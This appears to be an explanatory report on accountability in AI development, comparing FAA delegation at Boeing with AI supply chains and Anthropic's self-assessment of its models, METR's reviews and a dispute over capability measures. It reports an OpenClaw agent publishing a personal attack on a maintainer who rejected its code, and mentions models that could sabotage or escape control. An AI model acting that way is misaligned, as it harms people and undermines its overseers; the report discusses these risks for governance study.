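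The record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence that delegation works well, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that safety. The figure also leaves out everyone who died on the MAX, because they were flying with foreign airlines. The 787 also had trouble under the present system. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after its new lithium batteries caught fire.

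The argument from knowledge is better. A government engineer who sees an aircraft only through the manufacturer's documents is unlikely to know it as well as someone who works on it every day. A Boeing employee asked about the single sensor nearly three years before the first crash. If the FAA had done all the certification work itself, with no assessors inside Boeing, perhaps nobody would have raised the question.

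Ending delegation would also require far more government engineers. The FAA and Boeing recruit from much the same people, and both were struggling to keep experienced staff when the expert panel interviewed them. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA staff objected that the agency was moving its engineers from early oversight to audits after certification, when they would be less likely to find an unsafe feature. The unions did not demand an end to delegation.

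### What an assessor inside the company needs

The MAX's authorised representatives had the expertise to find the fault but lacked the protection to press their concerns. Rules against interference are of limited use if a manager decides the pay of an engineer who might delay that manager's project. At the time of the panel's review, Boeing's company supervisors were still taking part in annual audits of how the engineers performed their FAA work. Somebody outside the project needs to control an internal assessor's pay, promotion and job security, and this also applies to staff who test models at an AI company.

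The assessor also needs to be able to communicate directly with the regulator. Senator Cantwell's office (2020) noted that two official reviews had recommended stronger communication between the FAA and unit members. But this helps only if the regulator acts on the concerns that unit members raise. FAA staff told the expert panel that in some cases their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. An engineer who has seen this happen has little reason to risk a career by reporting a concern to the FAA.

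Protection and a direct line would not have been enough without full information, because the FAA could not ask about a redesign it had not heard of. It is less clear who should have told the FAA. The House committee criticised the representatives for passing on too little, but the expert panel later found that the FAA was pressing unit members for information beyond their delegated tasks, and told it to stop. The panel's advice was reasonable, because colleagues may stop confiding in an engineer they see as the government's informant, and some Boeing employees were already reluctant to discuss compliance with one another. The 2020 law therefore sensibly puts the main duty to disclose on the manufacturer. But a representative who knows that the company has withheld a result like the ten-second test should also have a duty to report it.

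## AI engineers: who they think is responsible

AI products often combine the work of several companies whose engineers have never met, whereas the Boeing employees who knew about the faults in MCAS worked for the same company. Someone who publishes a tool for training AI models may never learn that a firm three steps down the supply chain has used it in a hospital.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI to study how they think about responsibility. The interviewees came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. They did the interviews before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

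The engineers readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought preventing it was the job of someone outside their own team. Each engineer spoke for one part of a larger process, whereas Shelley-Egan's industrialists had spoken for whole companies.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with *modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Since the 1970s, programmers have given each part an interface, which lets other people use it without knowing how it works. A programmer can add a map to a website, for example, without knowing how the map draws roads. Large systems can't be built without modularity, but engineers come to treat responsibility the same way. Each takes responsibility for whether one module works and regards everything beyond the interface as other people's business. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and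 Nafus add that modularity also splits up knowledge. An engineer who cannot see where the data came from or where the product is going will find it hard to feel responsible for either.

### From the top of the chain to the bottom

A researcher near the start of the chain had developed a general method for making machine-learning models more accurate. He was pleased that its uses were "potentially endless", but when asked about misuse, he could think of nothing specific to his project. One participant at this end of the chain gave the example of someone who makes a pipe-making machine for a customer, who then uses it to make gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun."

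An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the parts, because other people had written them. He also left whoever used his work next to deal with any bias in the translations, reasoning that an engineer in that field would know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

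Near the bottom, a technical lead made virtual-reality software for defence companies. His firm vetted its customers, so it had more control over how people used its product than the other two engineers had. This fits the participants' view that control over harm increases as a product gets closer to its final use. But he left the social questions to the programme managers, who dealt with the customers, and he was glad that this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

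Employers encouraged this. One participant said he didn't think about responsible AI because nobody had given him time to. Another team had a contractor write its *model card*, a document describing a model's intended uses and limitations. Engineers tended to see such work as paperwork and preferred building features that customers would notice.

Bias and privacy were partial exceptions. Almost half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, and scandals about face recognition had made bias a normal topic at work. Even so, a military researcher who worried about statistical bias in a weapon was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of targets. Engineers seem to accept responsibility more easily for harms that the law or the press has already made part of somebody's job. If so, their views could change fairly quickly when the rules change.

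Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts, and all but one were men, so the interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The tone of the answers is still informative: the translation engineer began by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to research on ethics, and he did not sound as though he was making excuses. This is more worrying than an excuse would be, because people who make excuses usually suspect that they bear some responsibility.

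### How a better product can harm a patient

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, analysed who takes part in AI supply chains and what they can do when something goes wrong. They use a hypothetical example from health care, which involves four parties:

- A records company stores patients' data and passes it to the other systems.
- A transcription company supplies a model that turns doctors' speech into text and adds it to the records.
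- A third company supplies a model that reads the records and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
- A hospital uses all three products to treat patients.

The transcription company updates its model. The new version is more accurate overall but worse at a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. Suppose it now writes "hypertensive" (high blood pressure) when some doctors say "hypotensive" (low blood pressure). Low blood pressure is a warning sign of sepsis, so the third company's sepsis model underestimates the danger. Doctors respond too slowly to some of the sickest patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model because it no longer seems to work.

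All the companies could say that they had done their jobs. The transcription company improved its product and may not know that a sepsis model depends on it. The sepsis company changed nothing and may not know that the transcription company exists. The records company passed on the text correctly. The hospital tried the product before buying it, and it worked. The harm falls on the patient, who had no say in any of this.

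Hopkins and colleagues say that AI supply chains lack modularity, which seems to contradict Widder and Nafus. Both claims can be true if engineers work as though the parts were separate when they are not. The transcription model still takes in speech and produces text, so a programmer who checked only the interface would find nothing wrong. But the sepsis model depends on the pattern of errors in that text, and no interface describes that pattern.

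Switching to another sepsis model might not help the hospital either, because the new one could rely on the same faulty transcripts. A single company that owned the whole chain could find and repair the fault more easily, but it would have little reason to admit the fault or compensate anyone, and it could more easily blame the hospital for using the product badly.

### The problem of many hands

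Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She also described three other ways people avoid answering for software. They treat bugs as nobody's fault, blame the computer, or claim ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it.

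The phrase covers two difficulties. One is finding out who did what. Good records would help with this, and in the sepsis case investigators would use them to trace the harm to the transcription company's update. The other is finding somebody to blame, which can be hard even when the records are perfect and the cause is known. The investigators might still conclude that the company had behaved reasonably, since it had improved its product and had never heard of the sepsis model.

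*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated business may not know the risks of an AI system it uses. The supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably to protect commercial secrets. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or several products may interact to create a risk only when somebody uses them together. Making suppliers disclose what they know would deal with the first problem but do little about the other two. The sepsis case involves those two, so somebody has to test the whole system there after each update.

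*What's my role?* (2024) reports that the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed giving that sort of job to additional oversight bodies, and assigning conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. The records company deals with everyone else in the chain, so it might seem the natural choice to do the testing, but its priority would be to avoid liability for the others' failures, which gives it a reason not to test too thoroughly. The hospital has a better motive but probably less technical skill.

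### What people in AI have said since

Developers were passing responsibility down the chain before Widder and Nafus described it. Those in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users. But one who worked on health care AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, perhaps because harm to a patient was easy to picture.

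A larger study appeared in October 2026. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined an analysis of more than 370,000 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million social media posts with 57 interviews. They interviewed 30 people in 2021 and 27 in 2023, 13 of them both times, for a total of 44 participants. The participants, recruited through LinkedIn events about AI, included managers, data scientists, researchers and software engineers. Half lived in the United States.

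Most participants agreed that AI was already affecting society, but they struggled to say who was responsible for the problems. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody fully accountable for the whole. The most common answer was to blame the data. Simon said in 2023 that a computer is only as biased as what people put into it. Blaming the data explains where a bias comes from but not who is responsible for it, since people chose the data and decided it was good enough.

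Many participants thought moral questions were not part of technical work at all. Edward argued that AI is just a collection of methods, which a government could use to track dissidents or a biologist to count whales. Richard said, "I think I already have my ethics covered." Even Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, saw his role as explaining the trade-offs to the people who would choose between them.

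Other participants disagreed. Manish, a developer, said that he and his colleagues "can't blindly close our eyes" and blame the data. Divya thought that no group was solely responsible, but that only developers knew enough about how the data is processed to remove bias from it. Several participants wanted regulators to do more.

Anthis and colleagues did not try to find a representative sample, and only one of them coded the interviews. The interviews are also at least three years old, and AI companies have changed a great deal since 2023. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the arguments people use than of what most engineers think today.

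### Can it be impossible to hold anyone accountable?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they list 20 conditions under which, they argue, nobody can be held accountable for an AI system however hard people try. They based the list on a review of 15 papers and a reanalysis of interviews with 27 experts, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones and seven had a mixture of social and technical expertise.

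They split the problem of many hands into four conditions. The first two are that responsibility can be spread within one organisation or across several. The third is that it can keep spreading when AI systems train or start other AI systems. The fourth is that a powerful company can set the terms for everyone who depends on it and so escape rules that apply to others. One machine-learning engineer they quote compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined one saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

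Nguyen and colleagues also describe people who are responsible only in name, because they lack the authority to intervene. Another of their conditions, which came up repeatedly in the interviews but in none of the 15 papers, is that the people who build AI have often never heard of existing professional standards. If this is common, writing a better code of conduct will not help much.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their list of 20 conditions on a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had submitted code to a widely used software library. When a volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

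Nguyen and colleagues use "impossible" to mean that nobody can be held accountable while the existing arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays as it is. They accept that changing the arrangement would remove many of the conditions. For example, a rule that people must register their agents would have made it easier to find this one's operator. The conditions that no reform could remove mostly concern the AI itself, which cannot feel remorse or go to prison. But we hold drivers and manufacturers responsible for the harm done by cars, which cannot go to prison either. One of the experts made the same point about dogs, saying that if one bites you, you sue the owner. It is harder to know what to do when the owner could not have foreseen the bite, a problem philosophers discuss as a *responsibility gap*.

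### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 risks of AI, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible each kind of organisation or person was for addressing a risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily), and how vulnerable each was, on a similar scale.

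Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey treated as one group, received 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that these people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Companies that supply computing power received comparatively low ratings for responsibility, even though nobody could train a large model without them.

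Saeri and colleagues argue that a precaution built into a general-purpose model can reduce many risks at once, whereas the firms that deploy it and the people who use it may act too late or on too small a scale. The engineers Widder and Nafus heard from thought almost the opposite, that responsibility increased towards the end of the supply chain.

The two groups may have had different technologies in mind. A developer who releases an open-source tool cannot take it back once others have copied it, and may never find out who is using it. A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own computers can watch for misuse and refuse service. The comparison with the maker of pipe-making machines fits the open-source developer much better than the company.

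They may also have meant different things by responsibility. The survey asked about a forward-looking duty to address risks, whereas engineers who said they could not control misuse may have been thinking about blame.

The ratings do not show how developers and governments should share the work. When both are highly responsible for the same risk, each can wait for the other to act. Saeri and colleagues think developers have a reason to wait, because a company that slows down to make its model safer bears the loss itself while everyone else gets most of the benefit. They conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. One of the experts thought governments were even more responsible than private companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

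### Specialisation and the power to act

Engineers can fairly reply that nobody can understand the whole chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 major AI companies and similar organisations, searched public documents for their business relationships, and ended up with about 9,700 organisations. They say such chains arise because specialists work more efficiently. It would be unreasonable to expect the transcription company's engineers to become experts on sepsis.

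But specialists can stick to their own work and still tell others what they know. The transcription company could warn its customers before each update and report how well the model performs for different accents. The sepsis company could ask for this information before signing a contract, as buyers of physical goods often do. Widder and Nafus suggest treating the model card as a shared document where each company adds the problems it discovers. They also describe a more radical alternative, in which developers and users build a product together from the start. A team in North Carolina met community health workers every week for 19 months as part of developing a patient intake form. That probably produced a better form, but few companies would do it for every product.

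Sharing information also has drawbacks. It can expose commercial secrets. Widder and Nafus also cite research on AI start-ups whose founders hid their ethics work from investors, who did not want them to admit that their products had limitations.

The other reply is that engineers lack power. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists lack of power to act and modularity among four common barriers to responsible work on AI. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from a company announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it. Another participant did not know whether the US Army used the software he worked on, and wanted his employer to tell him.

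Some engineers had more power than this suggests. One team removed features that would have made it easy to turn a tool for detecting faces into one for identifying people, though others could still build such a tool with more work. An engineer on another team watched videos from a client that wanted "object tracking" and saw garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised that the software would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Erik, whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, went further and blocked his own company from automating a university's scholarship decisions for the government.

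The garment project stopped largely because one engineer happened to look at the videos. If a contractor had prepared the data, perhaps nobody on the team would have known what the client wanted. The engineers stopped it by delaying the work rather than objecting openly, so their managers may have learned nothing from it.

Lack of power therefore excuses an engineer for failing to cancel a contract, but usually not for failing to tell a manager or a customer about a danger. Managers have less of an excuse because they decide whether engineers have time to think about harm, whether engineers learn who the customers are, and whether anyone listens to their objections.

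### Being responsible and being thought responsible

The translation engineer's belief that the client is responsible does not make the client responsible. If it did, people could escape a duty just by being confident that it belonged to somebody else.

Interviews can still show that nobody is doing a job. If the engineer leaves bias to the client, and the client assumes the engineer has dealt with it, nobody is checking for it, whichever of them should be. Widder and Nafus recruited people from many organisations rather than following one product along its supply chain, so they could not show both sides of such a misunderstanding. A study that interviewed everyone behind a single product would be very useful.

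Interviews also provide evidence about facts that affect responsibility, such as what an engineer knew and whether anyone would have listened to a warning. Engineers' answers can be self-serving, but an investigator can often check them against emails and contracts, as the House committee did at Boeing.

The expert ratings have a different weakness. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (whether somebody should lead the effort to deal with a risk), capability (whether they have the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far they contribute to the harm). AI experts are well placed to judge capability and causal influence, but obligation is a moral and political question on which they have no special authority. A single rating also hides how much each component contributes to the score. A government with a strong duty to act but few skilled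 staff could get the same score as a computing company with plenty of skilled staff and a weaker duty, even though the government would need to hire people and the company might need a law that gave it a clearer duty.

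## Anthropic: a developer that assesses its own models

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accepts a duty that many engineers in AI supply chains leave to their customers. It trains some of the most capable general-purpose models and warns that such models could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. It also decides for itself whether its own models are safe enough to train and release. Anthropic is therefore an enactor that does much of a selector's work.

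Dario Amodei (2026), its chief executive, defends this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Years before he helped found Anthropic, he wondered whether he should work on AI at all, given its dangers. He decided that the danger depends on how people build the technology, so a careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a precaution, good candidates choose the company because of it, and rivals copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in it.

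Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore lowers the total risk only if the strategy reduces risk by more than the faster pace adds. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but he would find it hard to keep running Anthropic if he didn't, and his main example of other companies copying Anthropic comes from his own experience of recruiting.

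### A policy that Anthropic writes and applies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described levels of capability and the precautions each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not take those precautions in time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on policies of this kind.

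In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the precautions the company plans to take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

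Some scientists defend risky research similarly, by saying that someone else will do it anyway. The flu researchers showed that competitors can answer this by stopping together, and Anthropic's policy is a partial step towards that. The company promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions when it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race between secretive companies, which is roughly the present situation.

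The policy has four thresholds at which Anthropic thinks developers need stronger precautions:

- Models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- Models could replace the few experts who are able to develop new kinds.
- Models have so much access and independence that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe much more likely.
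- Models could automate or dramatically speed up important research, which for now means research on AI itself.

The events of autumn 2026 concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate there would be without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

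Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold gain. Over two years, the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To achieve that in one year while computing power still grows only threefold, developers have to improve their methods 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

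Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, making discoveries three times as fast takes about nine times as much labour. AI would have to contribute a very large amount of work to double the overall rate, and the resulting better models could then contribute more.

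Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests would show that it has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a *risk report*, in which its own experts argue about how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues criticise the draft. Amodei and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

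The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally see the report after the two men have approved it. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

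Anthropic also assesses its own progress on safety. It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system's results with those of paid outsiders. This is a sensible test, but the company set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

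### What METR gets to see

The main outside check on Anthropic's assessments of its own models has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has been independent since December 2023. It tests frontier models, reviews developers' safety claims and investigates incidents, such as a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

METR first examined one of Anthropic's risk reports in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In a March review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had represented most of its evidence on another model clearly.

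Two months later METR (2026) was much more critical, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff had used the survey despite these problems, though they are presumably as good at statistics as METR's.

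The terms of METR's work have varied widely. For an October review of a different part of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it asked for no redactions.

METR's study of research acceleration went much further. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, and figures on computing power and staffing. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

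METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, although it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. But METR depends on developers for access, and one that disliked its conclusions could grant less next time. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this problem. It excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and warns against those whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with AI developers. METR's May review suggests that it is willing to displease a company it hopes to review again.

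The policy requires outside review only when Anthropic decides that its models have crossed the threshold for automated research, and when someone in its leadership or on the trust judges that the public report leaves out too much for readers to assess the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic voluntarily shared everything else that METR saw in 2026.

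### Just under two, or roughly two

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

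The company's own policy called for stronger precautions at a figure of two, so readers needed to know how close the result was. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the report understated the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

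METR published this review on 5 November together with its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with considerable doubt.

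The main measurement METR could publish was an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

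On these numbers alone, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled. METR was more confident because it had seen other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. But it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

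Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows how to make AI speed up AI research, publishing it could bring about the race that Anthropic says it fears. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the material is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and shortly before METR's assessment came out, it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

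On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again. It had now decided that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

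Because Anthropic relied on expected progress, it could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong. The policy had always allowed for expected as well as observed progress, and a warning is most useful before the event, although the reliance on expectations looks convenient. In July, Anthropic had also made the threshold harder to meet by revising the definition to exclude cases where help from AI merely makes up for a slowdown with other causes. Four months later, the company announced that it had met the revised threshold.

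We can't tell whether METR's assessment prompted the decision. The prospectus may have mattered as much, since investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of one. Anthropic also had less to lose than under its original policy. Crossing the threshold now commits the company to ambitious work on security, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of its risk reports, but does not require it to stop.

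### Doubts among the staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Five days later, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

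The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is consistent with its policy, since a model that helps to design its successor could do harm without reaching a customer. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

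On paper, Anthropic's employees have better protection than the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. At least 200 of them can read the full risk reports. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and some of the people who receive these complaints do not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

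However, this reporting system deals with breaches of the policy, so an employee who believes that Anthropic followed every step and still reached the wrong decision has nothing to report. They can argue with colleagues, resign or talk to a journalist. Axios did not say how many employees were worried, so its report is weak evidence of how common the doubts are, but these employees have seen the models that outside critics have to guess about.

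### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that he presented it as a sequel to his September essay, in which he called on the industry to slow down. The delay applied to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft.

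StanislavKrym (2026), a forum user, reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also announced that Anthropic would withhold new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improved, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

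The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario "AI 2027", was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), its forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A 42-day delay can have so small an effect partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and Anthropic's competitors have not stopped either. When Anthropic starts training in January, it will probably have better methods than it had in November and can make up much of the lost time.

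Such an estimate depends on many assumptions about how research progresses, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of five for the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by even two weeks. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its next model much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. To judge that, an outsider would need to compare Anthropic's security in November and January, and Anthropic holds that information too.

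Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, and that the American lead over China is much too short to give them that time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the talks failed. If he is right, no single developer could make its models safe enough by assessing them carefully, because it could not give researchers the years they need.

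### A dispute over the yardstick

OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei announced the delay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*.

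Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The tester shows the model part of a passage, notes the probability it gave to the actual next word, and repeats this through the whole passage. Suppose the passage has two words to predict, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right word. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

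The measure is attractive for a regulator or a treaty because it is a single number, is easy to calculate, and doesn't require people to agree on what counts as a good essay or a dangerous skill. A developer can also track it while a model is still in training.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that it would push developers towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. This kind of training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A developer close to the limit could therefore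 keep improving its models this way with little change in the official score.

Kaplan's objections seem strong to anyone who wants to limit dangerous abilities, since people fear what a model can do, not how well it guesses the next word. But an index of test scores has its own problems, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was also becoming harder to measure what public models can do.

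The dispute resembles the one over cochlear implants, in which each camp favoured a test that suited its design. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic need be acting in bad faith, because a developer's researchers tend to trust the measures they regularly use. But both companies are enactors, and they were discussing which measure selectors should use to restrain them. In the implant case, it helped that the NIH paid for an evaluator who had no device of his own. Somebody who sells no models could likewise apply several measures to the same models and check which best predicts the abilities people worry about. The developers would have to share their unreleased models, or at least the models' scores.

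### Who knows, and who can afford to say so

The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know more about their models than outside assessors do, and know it sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that people who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. Anthropic's unreleased models made that much harder to believe. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to establish what some of the staff could see for themselves, and by the time it published, its findings described the previous month. If assessors wait for a model's release, the model may already have helped to build the next one before they start.

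Self-assessment has also produced some awkward admissions. Anthropic told investors that its research had reached a point it regards as dangerous. It also invited METR back after a critical review and gave it more access than it had expected. These actions suggest that Anthropic wanted more than reassurance.

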